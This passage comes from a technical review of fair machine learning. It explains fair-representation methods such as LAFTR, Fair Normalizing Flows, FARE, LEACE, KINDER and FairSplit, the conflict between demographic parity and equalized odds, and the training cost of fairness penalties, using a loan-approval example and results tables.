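This can remove too much when S and the label are related, because Z may also lose information that predicts the label. Louizos and colleagues therefore added the label to the model, so that Z must also predict it. But a label correlated with S can bring information about S back into Z, so they also penalized the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares similarities within and between the groups as HSIC does for two groups of equal size, but here it uses representations instead of scores.

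Computing MMD exactly requires the similarity of every pair of people in a mini-batch. Louizos and colleagues approximated it with 500 random Fourier features, which are cosine functions of Z with random frequencies and shifts. These are chosen so that the inner product of two people's features is close to their Gaussian-kernel similarity. MMD is then roughly the squared distance between the groups' average features.

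### Training against an adversary

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, replaced the fixed measure of distance with a trained one. Their method, LAFTR, has an encoder, a head, a decoder and an adversary that guesses S from Z. The objective is

α × prediction loss + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversary's score

The encoder, head and decoder minimize it, and the adversary maximizes its own score. For demographic parity, the score is

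1 − (average error on group A) − (average error on group B)

The adversary outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means group A and 0 means group B. Its error is the distance between its output and the correct value. If its average output is 0.7 for group A and 0.4 for group B, its average errors are 0.3 and 0.4. The score is then 0.3, which is also the difference between the two average outputs.

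Madras and colleagues proved that the best possible adversary scores at least as high as the demographic parity gap of any head on Z. Suppose a head approves 65% of group A and 30% of group B. An adversary could copy the head, guessing "A" for everyone it approves, and score 0.35, so the best adversary scores at least 0.35. If the best adversary scores close to zero, every head approves both groups at nearly the same rate.

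For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label, and the score averages its errors separately for each combination of group and label. The training criterion affected both fairness gaps in a comparison in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018). LAFTR had a demographic parity gap of 0.029 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.244 when trained for demographic parity, and gaps of 0.125 and 0.074 when trained for equalized odds. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), Zhao, Coston and colleagues instead use two adversaries, one for each value of the label.

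Averaging the adversary's loss within each group also protects against unbalanced data. Earlier methods trained the adversary with cross-entropy over everyone, and Madras and colleagues constructed an example where this misguides the adversary because one group is much larger than the other.

LAFTR's settings depend on what the bank knows about later tasks. For a known task, Madras and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0. For unknown tasks they set β = 1, because otherwise the adversary would remove any information not needed to predict the original label. Setting α = 0 worked better in practice.

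### Gradient reversal and instability

Madras and colleagues alternated between a step for the encoder, head and decoder, with the adversary held fixed, and a step for the adversary. A common alternative is gradient reversal, which *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) used in its version of LAFTR. An extra layer between the encoder and the adversary passes Z through unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder, so one backward pass can update the adversary and the other networks together.

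Suppose an applicant from group A has a representation Z that is a single number, 0.5. The adversary estimates the probability that the applicant is from group A as σ(wZ), which is 0.73 when w = 2. With a cross-entropy loss, the gradient on w is −0.13, so the adversary's update raises w and makes its estimate more accurate. The gradient on Z is −0.54, so an ordinary update would raise Z and also help the adversary. Gradient reversal changes this gradient to +0.54. With a step size of 0.1, Z then falls to 0.45 and the adversary's estimate falls to 0.71, closer to 0.5.

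This kind of training is often unstable, because the best update for each model depends on the other model's current weights. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) demonstrated this with artificial data. Each person had two features. Group A clustered around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), group B around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the label was 1 when both features had the same sign. Multiplying both features by −1 for everyone in group B is a perfect solution, because the groups then overlap completely and the sign of the first feature gives the label. Yet in 100 runs with different random seeds, adversarial training rarely produced a representation from which nobody could recover S.

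*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) explains why even stable adversarial training can leave a representation unfair. The best adversary's score is an upper bound on unfairness, but the adversary in use has a fixed size and takes only one or a few training steps for each update of the encoder. Its score is therefore a lower bound on the best adversary's score, and minimizing a lower bound guarantees little. In the paper's tests of two other adversarial methods, even a model no more complex than the original adversary could easily predict S once each number in Z was rescaled to a standard range, a routine step before fitting a classifier.

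### What the adversary reads

Some methods give the adversary only the head's predictions Ŷ, sometimes with the true label. Madras and colleagues showed that the best such adversary's score equals the gap in the predictions, so training against it is equivalent to adding a fairness penalty.

Like a penalty, such an adversary can't push the bank's encoder to remove Z₂, because the head doesn't use Z₂. An adversary that takes Z as input can use Z₂ to predict S, so its gradient pushes the encoder to remove Z₂.

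Madras and colleagues compared the two designs on the Health data. They trained encoders on the records of more than 60,000 patients, using whether a patient was over 70 as the sensitive attribute. They then froze each encoder and trained new heads, with no fairness measure, to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. The table shows the equalized-odds gap (the sum of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates), averaged over the ten tasks. It also shows how accurately a probe guessed the age group from Z, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

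| Input to the new heads | Average equalized-odds gap | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.26 | – |
| Z from plain training | 0.24 | 78.7% |
| Z from training with a fairness penalty | 0.23 | 78.4% |
| Z from an adversary that read predictions | 0.25 | 78.6–78.7% |
| Z from LAFTR | 0.16 | 76.1% |

The penalty and the adversary applied to predictions did little to improve fairness on the new tasks. LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks, but its largest gap was still 0.44, and the probe predicted group membership slightly more accurately than always guessing the larger group.

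### A smaller adversary

Kim and colleagues shrink the adversary to a single sigmoid unit. Their method, sIPM-LFR, measures the distance between groups as

d = max over θ, μ of | average of σ(θ·Z + μ) in A − average of σ(θ·Z + μ) in B |

The distance d is an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages that any function in a chosen family can produce. This family is small, but Kim and colleagues proved that d is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

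For example, suppose the values of Z are 0.55 and 0.55 for group A and 0.9 and 0.2 for group B. The averages are equal, but a very steep sigmoid centered at 0.7 gives about 0 for both members of A and about 1 and 0 for the members of B, so the groups' average outputs differ by about 0.5. A developer who puts a steep sigmoid in a fairness penalty has to choose its slope in advance, whereas sIPM-LFR searches during training for the slope and threshold that separate the groups most.

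The search is approximate, as with other adversaries, and takes a few gradient steps, such as five, for each update of the encoder. Kim and colleagues report that it is lighter and more stable than training against a deep network. They also proved that a small d limits the unfairness of broad classes of heads, including those that a shallow neural network can approximate well. These bounds apply to smooth functions of the head's score, so they are weaker than a bound on approvals at a hard threshold.

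### Bounds on information

Gupta and colleagues proved that the demographic parity gap of any head is limited by I(Z; S), the mutual information between the representation and the sensitive attribute. Their method, FCRL, therefore tries to minimize an upper bound on I(Z; S) without an adversary. Its objective is to maximize

I(Y; Z | S) − λ I(Z; S)

The first term is the information that Z gives about the label once S is known. Using I(Y; Z) instead would make the two terms conflict. If group A repays more often, group membership helps predict repayment, so rewarding all information about the label would encourage the encoder to include S in Z. In practice, the head receives S along with Z while the encoder is training, so Z doesn't need to supply the information that comes from S. On Adult, this change let the demographic parity gap fall sharply with only a slight loss of accuracy.

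To estimate the second term, Gupta and colleagues use an identity that holds because Z depends only on X and random noise:

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

The information Z contains about a person's group S equals the total information it contains about the person's data X, minus the information it contains about X once S is known. The total information about X has a simple upper bound, the same divergence from a standard normal distribution that the variational autoencoder uses. Some earlier work penalized only this total, which also removes information about X that is unrelated to S.

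The second quantity needs a lower bound, which comes from contrastive estimation. For each applicant, the computer compares the applicant's own Z with those of other people in the same group, and training raises

log [ exp f(z, x, s) / average of exp f(z̃, x, s) ]

Here f is a learned function that scores how well a representation matches a record, and each z̃ belongs to someone in the same group. The value is high if Z distinguishes people within their group. The method needs no decoder because it doesn't reconstruct X. In the experiments, it reached smaller gaps than a version based on reconstruction.

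Together, the two bounds give an upper bound on I(Z; S), so minimizing it limits how large I(Z; S) can be. But Gupta and colleagues found that the method worked better when they doubled the weight of the contrastive term, and with that weight the training objective is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

### Invertible encoders

Balunović and colleagues' method, Fair Normalizing Flows (FNF), can calculate the best adversary instead of training one. The best adversary guesses whichever group makes the observed Z more likely, so it needs the probability density of Z in each group. An ordinary neural network can map many inputs to the same Z, which makes that density impractical to compute. A normalizing flow is a neural network made of invertible steps, so each Z comes from exactly one X, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of Z.

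FNF uses one flow for each group. Suppose incomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10,000, around a mean of $50,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B. Someone who knows only a person's income can guess the group correctly 69% of the time. If each flow subtracts its group's mean and divides by the standard deviation, both groups end up with a standard normal distribution and the best guess is right half the time. An income of $45,000 becomes −0.5 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the encoder needs each person's group as an input, including when the bank encodes new applicants.

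Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a sample from each group and pass it through that group's flow.
2. Compute the density of each resulting Z under both groups' distributions.
3. Average the logarithms of the density ratios, which estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions.
4. Update both flows and the head to reduce (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × the sum of the two divergences.

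Training uses the divergences instead of the statistical distance, which has no useful gradient because the best adversary's guesses are yes/no. The sum of the divergences, divided by four, is at least the square of the statistical distance. FNF reliably produced fair representations on the artificial data where adversarial training failed.

For categorical data, such as job types, the bank can skip training flows. It sorts the possible records by how common they are in each group and matches them in order, the most common in A with the most common in B. This gives the smallest statistical distance possible for an invertible encoder, but it can match likely repayers with likely defaulters. Balunović and colleagues therefore add a version that matches only records with the same predicted label, and choose at random between the two matchings.

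FNF requires the distribution of X in each group, which in practice the bank has to estimate. The guarantee holds for the estimated distributions, and errors in the estimates weaken it.

### A decision tree with k cells

FARE, by Jovanović and colleagues, avoids estimating densities by allowing only k possible values of Z. It uses a decision tree, which repeatedly splits people by a feature, such as debt above or below some amount, until each person is in one of k cells. Everyone in a cell receives the same Z, made up of the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature among the training records in that cell. The assignment to cells involves no randomness, unlike the assignment to prototypes in Zemel and colleagues' method.

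An ordinary tree chooses splits that separate the labels. It measures how mixed a cell is by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive labels. This is 0 if all the labels are the same and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. FARE's criterion also rewards cells that mix the groups:

(1 − λ) × Gini_Y + λ × (0.5 − Gini_S)

Gini_S applies the same formula to group membership, and λ ranges from 0 to 1. The tree picks the split with the lowest average value across the new cells, weighted by cell size.

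Of the bank's forty applicants, 15 would repay. Suppose a split by address puts 14 people from group A and 1 from group B in one cell, where 11 would repay, and everyone else in the other. A split by debt puts 10 people from each group in each cell, where 12 would repay in one and 3 in the other.

| Split | Gini_Y | 0.5 − Gini_S | Criterion at λ = 0 | Criterion at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.315 | 0.225 | 0.315 | 0.270 |
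| Debt | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.184 |

An ordinary tree would split by address, which separates repayers from defaulters better than debt does but also nearly separates the groups. A tree with λ above about 0.19 splits by debt instead.

Because Z has only k values, the bank can count how many people from each group are in each cell, and FARE's certificate is based on these counts. The cells are also easy to describe. In one six-cell tree trained on US census data, one cell held people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. However, the head can't distinguish between people in the same cell.

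### Erasing S from an existing representation

Many organizations already have an encoder, often a large pretrained model, and don't want to train another. They can use concept erasure, which edits the representations the encoder produces. The best-known linear method, *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), is based on the theorem that no linear classifier can predict S from Z better than a constant guess if and only if the average of Z is the same in every group. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at that group's average point, so if these points coincide, the classifier can't gain anything by using Z.

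LEACE makes the averages equal while changing Z as little as possible. The formula is

r(z) = z − W⁺ P W (z − E[Z])

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the representation so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P picks out the part correlated with S in the rescaled space, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The calculation uses only averages and covariances, so there is no training loop.

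Whitening preserves useful information. Suppose the groups differ on average in Z₂ but not in Z₁, Z₁ and Z₂ each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The simplest fix is to replace everyone's Z₂ with the overall average. LEACE instead replaces it with the best linear prediction of Z₂ from Z₁, which is the average plus half of the person's deviation in Z₁. Both methods make the groups' averages equal, but the mean squared change in Z₂ is 0.75 with LEACE and 1 with the simple fix.

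As with a fairness penalty, two groups can have equal averages but different values. If the values of Z are 0.55 and 0.55 in one group and 0.9 and 0.2 in the other, LEACE changes nothing because both averages are already 0.55, and a nonlinear head can still separate the groups.

Another limit of LEACE, identified in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that S can remain predictable among people with the same label. Suppose the bank makes the groups' averages equal among repayers and also among defaulters. If half of group A repays but only a quarter of group B does, the groups' overall averages still differ by 0.25 times the distance between the average repayer and the average defaulter. They can be equal only if that distance is zero, and then no linear head can predict repayment. When S and the label are related, the bank must therefore give up at least one of equality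 overall, equality within each label, and a useful linear head.

TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, equalizes the averages within each label. It doesn't remove what the label itself reveals about S. At the bank, for example, 10 of the 15 repayers are in group A. He and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition, as the sensitive attribute. TC-LEACE recovered most of the utility that linear heads lost under LEACE, and chest tubes were about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as they were under LEACE. To fit it, the bank needs both S and the label for the same people.

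### Erasure in a lifted space

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, extend erasure beyond linear differences in three steps:

1. Lift each Z into a longer list of random Fourier features, the same cosine functions that speed up MMD.
2. Average the lifted features for each group, updating the averages as new mini-batches arrive.
3. Find the directions in which the group averages differ, using a singular value decomposition, and project them out.

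The lift exposes differences that ordinary averages miss. If one group has the values 0.55 and 0.55 and the other has 0.9 and 0.2, both average 0.55, but the feature cos(5z) averages −0.92 in the first group and 0.16 in the second. KINDER removes this difference, and the head takes the remaining lifted features as input. S is needed to compute the projection but not to apply it to new people. Higher-order versions also remove differences in statistics such as covariances.

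The basic version of the method equalizes the groups' average lifted features. By LEACE's theorem, this prevents linear heads on those features from detecting S, but a nonlinear head might still detect it. The guarantee therefore depends on the type of classifier, although Mogharabin and colleagues describe the method as independent of any particular one. Their proof of full independence from S requires further assumptions about how the groups differ or how much the chosen averages capture.

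They compared erasure methods on representations from BERT, a language model, using two datasets. Bios has short biographies to classify by occupation, and Moji has social media posts. The gap in the table is the largest difference in true-positive rates between groups for any class, in percentage points.

| Method | Bios accuracy | Bios gap | Moji accuracy | Moji gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.9% | 47.3 | 80.1% | 25.6 |
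| LEACE | 80.7% | 45.2 | 79.9% | 26.3 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 41.5 | 79.2% | 16.7 |

KINDER reduced the gap more on both datasets, though large gaps remained. On Bios, LEACE did slightly better on a measure that averages the gap over all occupations. KINDER's higher accuracy on Bios may come partly from the lift, which supplies nonlinear features to a simple head.

KINDER can also be part of the network during training, so that the encoder and head adapt to the projection. On MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records, the original model had an accuracy of 91.9% and an F1 of 39.9%. When Mogharabin and colleagues fitted a new linear head to KINDER's output, accuracy fell to 80.6%, and it fell to 78.3% with LEACE. When they trained the whole network with KINDER in place, accuracy was 92.0% and F1 rose to 45.5%. The gap between racial groups fell from 23.2 to 15.4 points, but the gap between age groups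 rose from 2.5 to 3.3.

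## Can the two routes be used together?

Both routes minimize a loss of the same form:

task loss + λ × dependence on S

A fairness penalty measures how much the predictions Ŷ depend on S, while fair-representation learning measures how much Z does. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups in-processing methods on this basis, with categories that include aligning representations across groups, matching prediction statistics, and reducing the dependence of predictions on S.

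Often the same measure works in either place. HSIC is one example, and distance covariance is another. Distance covariance is zero only if two variables are independent, and it uses distances where HSIC uses similarities. With two groups of equal size, a simple estimate is

⅛ × (2 × average distance between A and B − average distance within A − average distance within B)

The squared distance covariance between score and group is 0.075 when the scores are 0.8 and 0.6 in group A and 0.4 and 0.2 in group B. It is still 0.044 when the scores are 0.55 and 0.55 in group A and 0.9 and 0.2 in group B, although the group averages are equal. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) applies a distance covariance penalty to predictions. It joins all the sensitive attributes into one vector, so the penalty also detects gaps between combinations of attributes, which separate penalties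 for each attribute can miss.

### Penalizing the representation during fine-tuning

Shi, Kong and Jiang (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, apply distance covariance (DC) to the representation instead. They start from a pretrained model, such as BERT for text or ResNet-18 for images, and insert a small network between it and the classifier. The network outputs a new representation Z of the same length as the old one. Training adjusts the network and the classifier together to minimize

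prediction loss + λ × DC(S, Z) − μ × DC(Y, Z)

The last term rewards a representation that depends on the label. This version aims at demographic parity. The equalized-odds version, which Shi and colleagues used in their experiments, calculates DC(S, Z) separately among people with the same label and takes a weighted average.

If DC(S, Z) is zero, every head on Z is fair. The paper also states that no function of Z can have a larger distance covariance with S than Z itself, but this is not true in general, because doubling every number in Z doubles the distance covariance. A small value may therefore mean only that the numbers in Z are small, and a head can undo that with larger weights. The term that rewards dependence on the label discourages this shrinking, but a low penalty still doesn't guarantee that every head is fair.

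To test whether the fairness came from the representation or from the classifier trained with it, Shi and colleagues froze the representation Z and trained a new head without any fairness measure. The table shows accuracy and the gap in true-positive rates between groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Plain training | Classifier trained with the penalty | New head on the frozen Z |
|---|---|---|---|
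| Bios | 79.8%, gap 15.6 | 77.9%, gap 9.0 | 77.8%, gap 9.5 |
| Moji | 71.2%, gap 39.0 | 74.6%, gap 10.5 | 74.2%, gap 10.9 |
| Adult | 77.7%, gap 3.6 | 79.2%, gap 3.4 | 79.3%, gap 3.5 |
| Bank | 90.7%, gap 2.4 | 90.6%, gap 2.3 | 90.1%, gap 2.7 |

On the two text datasets, the new heads kept nearly all of the improvement, so most of it came from Z. But the new heads predicted the same labels the encoder was trained on, so this does not test reuse for other tasks. The two tabular datasets provide little evidence because their gaps were small to begin with, and plain training reached only 77.7% on Adult, well below the 85.4% that Han and colleagues reported.

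The method can also handle several attributes at once, but less effectively. On CelebA, with "wavy hair" as the label, plain training left a gap of 29.1 points between men and women. The penalty cut the gap to 3.5 points when sex was the only sensitive attribute, but only to 12.1 when it also covered hair color and skin color.

### Splitting the embedding

A penalty on the whole representation Z (also called the embedding) makes the encoder remove information about S. *FairSplit*, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues, lets the encoder keep this information in a part of Z that the head cannot use. A mask of zeros and ones splits the m numbers in Z into the Fair Space Z_f, where the mask is 1, and the Sensitive Space Z_s, where it is 0. The head uses only Z_f for prediction.

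The training objective is

prediction loss + compression loss + ρ_f × HSIC(Z_f, S) − ρ_s × HSIC(Z_s, S)

The two HSIC terms have opposite signs, so training makes the Fair Space less dependent on S and the Sensitive Space more dependent on it. The compression loss pulls each person's Z_f toward the average for their label and their Z_s toward the average for their group.

Gradient descent can't train the mask, because its values are only 0 or 1. Instead, after each update of the weights, the computer calculates two quantities for every number in Z. V_Y is how much the number varies among people with the same label, and V_S is how much it varies among people in the same group. It then finds the b between 0 and 1 that minimizes

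b² V_Y + (1 − b)² V_S

The solution is b = V_S / (V_Y + V_S). The computer smooths b over many mini-batches and rounds it to 0 or 1.

Suppose one number in the bank's embedding describes an applicant's debt, with V_Y = 2 and V_S = 6. Then b = 0.75, so the number goes into the Fair Space. Another describes the neighborhood, with V_Y = 6 and V_S = 1, so b = 0.14 and it goes into the Sensitive Space. A third, for income, has V_Y = 2 and V_S = 3. It goes into the Fair Space because b = 0.6, but it reflects the group S as well as the label. The mask alone therefore doesn't remove all information about S from the Fair Space, which needs its own HSIC term.

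Shkabrii and colleagues train with the prediction loss alone for the first 50 of 150 steps and then add the other terms. They found that fairness terms worked better on a classifier that had already learned the task. They gave every fairness method in their comparisons the same 50 steps of prediction-only training.

### A bound on the parity gap

Shkabrii and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the parity gap:

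gap in average raw outputs ≤ c × B × √(K × d_f) × √HSIC(Z_f, S)

d_f is the number of dimensions in the Fair Space, K is the number of outputs of the head, and B is the largest absolute value of the head's weights. The constant c depends on the group sizes and is at most √2 divided by the share of people in the smallest group. The HSIC in the bound uses linear kernels, but training uses a Gaussian kernel.

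For example, suppose there are two groups of equal size, so c = 2.83. The Fair Space has four numbers, and each has an average that is 0.1 higher in group A. The HSIC is then 0.005. If the head has one output and its largest weight is 0.5, the bound is

2.83 × 0.5 × √4 × √0.005 = 0.2

If all four weights are 0.5, the gap is exactly 0.2. If two are 0.5 and two are −0.5, the differences cancel and the gap is zero.

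The bound applies only to linear heads and covers only average raw outputs, which can be equal across groups even when approval rates differ. It can also be loose. On trained models, it was 2.4 times the actual gap in raw outputs on CelebA and 14.3 times the gap on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which the smallest group was 5% of the total.

Making the Fair Space smaller does little for fairness by itself, though the formula might suggest otherwise. On Adult, plain training had a gap of 19.8 points with an embedding of 32 numbers and 17.5 points with 512. On CelebA, when Shkabrii and colleagues removed the HSIC term on the Fair Space, the mask kept only 25 of 512 numbers, but the parity gap was 51.7 points, almost the same as with plain training.

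### Where should the penalty go?

Shkabrii and colleagues tested several placements of an HSIC penalty on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. The gaps are in percentage points and are based on final decisions, not raw outputs. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. All figures are averages over five seeds.

| Method | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Average precision |
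|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.8 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| HSIC on predictions | 23.9 | 11.6 | 81.3 |
| HSIC on the whole embedding | 26.6 | 18.4 | 80.7 |
| Mask, with no loss terms on the Sensitive Space | 22.2 | 9.1 | 80.1 |
| Full FairSplit | 18.3 | 5.2 | 80.4 |

Moving the penalty from the predictions to the whole embedding widened the parity gap by 2.7 points, about twice the standard deviation between seeds, and slightly lowered average precision. The improvement came from splitting the embedding. Adding the mask cut the gap to 22.2 points, and adding the loss terms on the Sensitive Space cut it to 18.3.

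One likely reason is that "attractive" is related to sex in this dataset, with a base-rate gap of 40 points, so an embedding that predicts the label well must contain some information about sex. A penalty on the whole embedding can only suppress that information, while the split can move some of it to where the head cannot use it.

The average precisions are similar partly because of how Shkabrii and colleagues chose the settings for each method in their main comparison. They considered only settings that kept at least 95% of plain training's average precision on validation data, then chose the one with the smallest parity gap. The method that came closest to FairSplit was a penalty on predictions that targeted the gap at the worst threshold. Its parity gap of 20.4 points and average precision of 80.6 were within about one standard deviation of FairSplit's result.

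FairSplit had a clearer advantage on Adult, where its equal-opportunity gap was 8.2 points, compared with 27.8 for the HSIC penalty on predictions. The two were closer on demographic parity, with gaps of 1.0 and 1.9 points, and the best method had a gap of 0.7. Average precision was about 73 for both, down from 76.7 with plain training. FairSplit had a larger gap at the worst threshold, at 19.8 points compared with 11.2 for the HSIC penalty.

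These gains don't require a linear head, though a linear head helps. With a nonlinear head on CelebA, FairSplit cut the parity gap from 53.7 to 23.1 points. A nonlinear head can use information about S that a linear head can't, and nonlinear probes could still recover S from the Fair Space.

The method also depends on accurate records of S. When Shkabrii and colleagues deleted 30% of the sensitive labels in CelebA, the parity gap rose from 18.3 to 28.0 points. When they flipped 30% of them at random, it rose to 53.1 points, so the whole benefit disappeared.

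### Frozen foundation models

FairSplit doesn't require retraining a large model. Shkabrii and colleagues froze the weights of three pretrained image models, two versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2. They trained a small network with 256 outputs on top of each model and used FairSplit to divide those outputs. The label was "high cheekbones" in CelebA and the sensitive attribute was sex.

They then froze the small network and the mask and trained a new linear head on the Fair Space to predict a different label, "young", without using S. They compared this with the same procedure after plain training.

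| Pretrained model | Numbers in the Fair Space | Parity gap, plain → FairSplit | Average precision, plain → FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 174 of 256 | 21.4 → 9.1 | 96.5 → 93.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 168 of 256 | 23.4 → 12.2 | 96.6 → 93.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 166 of 256 | 23.5 → 9.1 | 95.2 → 90.9 |

The parity gap roughly halved for all three models, while average precision fell by 3.0 to 4.3 points. Shkabrii and colleagues chose the settings on CLIP ViT-L/14 and reused them for the other two models. This suggests that a penalty inside the network can reduce the parity gap of a head added after training, though the evidence covers only one pair of labels from the same photographs.

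### Penalizing both places at once

A developer can also penalize the representation and the predictions in the same training run. In theory, the penalty on predictions is redundant if the penalty on the representation works perfectly. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) proves this for rules that recommend one of several treatments to each person. If even the best possible adversary cannot predict a person's group from the encoder's output, any output layer recommends each treatment at the same rate in both groups.

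Since adversarial training rarely reaches that point, Chen and colleagues add a penalty on the squared covariance between S and the network's outputs. Their objective is

treatment loss + α × covariance penalty − β × adversary's loss

The combined method was tested on data from a stroke trial with four treatment options and an email marketing campaign that compared three strategies. Removing either the adversary or the covariance penalty made the recommendations less equal, and removing both made them less equal still. The combined method lost less than 1% of the treatment value (the average outcome that the recommendations would produce) compared with the version that had neither.

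On the email data, raising the covariance penalty's weight, α, steadily narrowed the gap between groups. Raising the adversary's weight, β, narrowed the gap only up to 0.05 and generally widened it after that, so the covariance penalty was more predictable to tune. The adversary was a linear classifier, which detects only differences between group averages. The proof assumes the best possible adversary, so it does not cover the method as Chen and colleagues ran it.

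They also compared joint training with a two-stage method that first learns a fair representation and then fits a treatment rule to it. Joint training gave a smaller gap on the stroke data (3.7 points versus 5.8) and on records of critically ill patients (1.2 versus 2.6), but a larger gap on the email data (4.8 versus 3.1).

*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) combines penalties in a different way. With a linear head, each number in Z contributes its value times its weight to the raw output. Suppose that among applicants who would repay, debt adds 0.3 more to the average output in group A than in group B, while neighborhood adds 0.3 less. The average outputs are equal, so a penalty on their difference is zero. The paper adds a second penalty on the absolute difference between the groups in each contribution, so the two differences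 can't cancel.

They added it to three existing equalized-odds penalties and trained 960 models on skin-lesion photographs and retinal scans for glaucoma. The equalized-odds gap fell from 5.5–6.0 points to 3.7–4.2 on skin lesions, and from 7.2–8.3 to 6.1–7.2 on glaucoma. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, changed by at most 0.4 points.

These gains are probably overstated. Özbulak and colleagues used the test data to choose the settings with the smallest gap among those with nearly the best accuracy. They trained 25 combinations of weights for each joint method but only 5 for each single penalty, so the joint methods had more chances to get a low gap by luck.

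Like a penalty on predictions, this second penalty gives the encoder no reason to remove information that the head ignores.

### When the criteria conflict

Chen and colleagues aimed both of their terms at equal treatment rates, and Özbulak and colleagues aimed both of theirs at equalized odds. Problems arise when the two terms have different targets, for example when one team trains the encoder for demographic parity and another adds an equalized-odds penalty to the head.

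Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show the conflict with simple algebra. A group's approval rate is the approval rate among its repayers times their share of the group, plus the same product for its defaulters:

approval rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Equalized odds makes both the same in the two groups. Suppose the base rates are 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The approval rates are then

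A: 0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR

B: 0.4 × TPR + 0.6 × FPR

and the difference between them is

0.2 × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires this difference in approval rates to be zero. Since the base rates differ by 0.2, TPR must equal FPR, which means that a defaulter is as likely to get a loan as a repayer, as would happen if the bank approved loans by lottery. With a useful classifier, such as one with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the bank approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B.

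*Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) already gives a proof of this result, which it credits to Barocas and colleagues. The conflict remains when scores replace yes/no decisions. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), when base rates differ, a score that meets both criteria contains no information about the label.

In practice an encoder usually leaves a small parity gap, which relaxes the conflict only slightly. If the encoder guarantees that no head on Z can have a gap above 0.05, a head with equalized odds needs 0.2 × (TPR − FPR) ≤ 0.05, so its TPR can exceed its FPR by at most 0.25. With groups of equal size, it is right at most 62.5% of the time, compared with 60% for guessing "repay" for everyone in A and "default" for everyone in B. Raising the penalty weight on the head can't fix this, because the encoder has already removed the information the head would need.

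The same formula explains why FairSplit's small equalized-odds gap on CelebA came with a parity gap of 18.3 points. With a base-rate gap of 40 points, a classifier with exactly equal odds and that parity gap would have TPR − FPR of about 0.46. Shrinking the parity gap to zero while keeping equal odds would make TPR equal to FPR, so the predictions would be useless.

The bank can avoid the conflict by requiring only equal opportunity from the head, which *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes as compatible with demographic parity even when base rates differ. For example, the bank could satisfy both criteria by approving 80% of repayers and 50% of all applicants in each group. It would then have to approve 5% of defaulters in group A and 30% in group B, so it would make many more bad loans in group B.

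Alternatively, the encoder can be trained for equalized odds, as in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. An equalized-odds penalty on the head then has the same goal and can correct violations that remain after the encoder is trained.

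## What does each route add to a training step?

Training repeats one step many thousands of times, so any work a method adds to that step accumulates. Suppose the bank's network has 100 inputs, an encoder with two layers of 256 numbers each, and a head with one output. It has about 92,000 weights, and each mini-batch contains B = 1,024 past loans.

### One step of plain training

The forward pass turns the inputs into scores, using each weight about once per applicant, which takes about 94 million multiplications for the batch. The backward pass computes the gradients and takes roughly twice as many. The computer then adjusts each weight once. The whole step needs about 280 million multiplications.

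For each weight, the computer stores the weight, its gradient, and two running averages that Adam, a common training algorithm, uses to set the size of each change. At 4 bytes per number, that takes 1.5 MB for the whole model. The backward pass also needs each layer's outputs, called activations, for every applicant in the batch, which take another 2.5 MB. The total of 4 MB depends on the size of the model and the batch, but not on how many loans the bank has on record.

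### Adding up the extras

A penalty on the gap between the groups' average scores adds almost nothing to a training step. It requires only the two averages and their gradients, which take a few thousand operations, growing in proportion to the batch size B. The penalty is added to the prediction loss, so one backward pass handles both.

A kernel penalty such as HSIC compares every pair of applicants, so a batch of B applicants needs B² similarities. For a batch of 1,024, that is about a million similarities, which take 4 MB, as much as the rest of the step. Computing them from scores takes little computation, but computing them from representations takes 256 multiplications per pair. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii and colleagues) applies HSIC to two parts of the embedding, so it needs a matrix for each part and a third for the group labels, about 13 MB in total. Evaluating the HSIC formula tr(KHLH)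 by multiplying the matrices takes over a billion multiplications per product, while subtracting row and column averages gives the same result in a few million operations.

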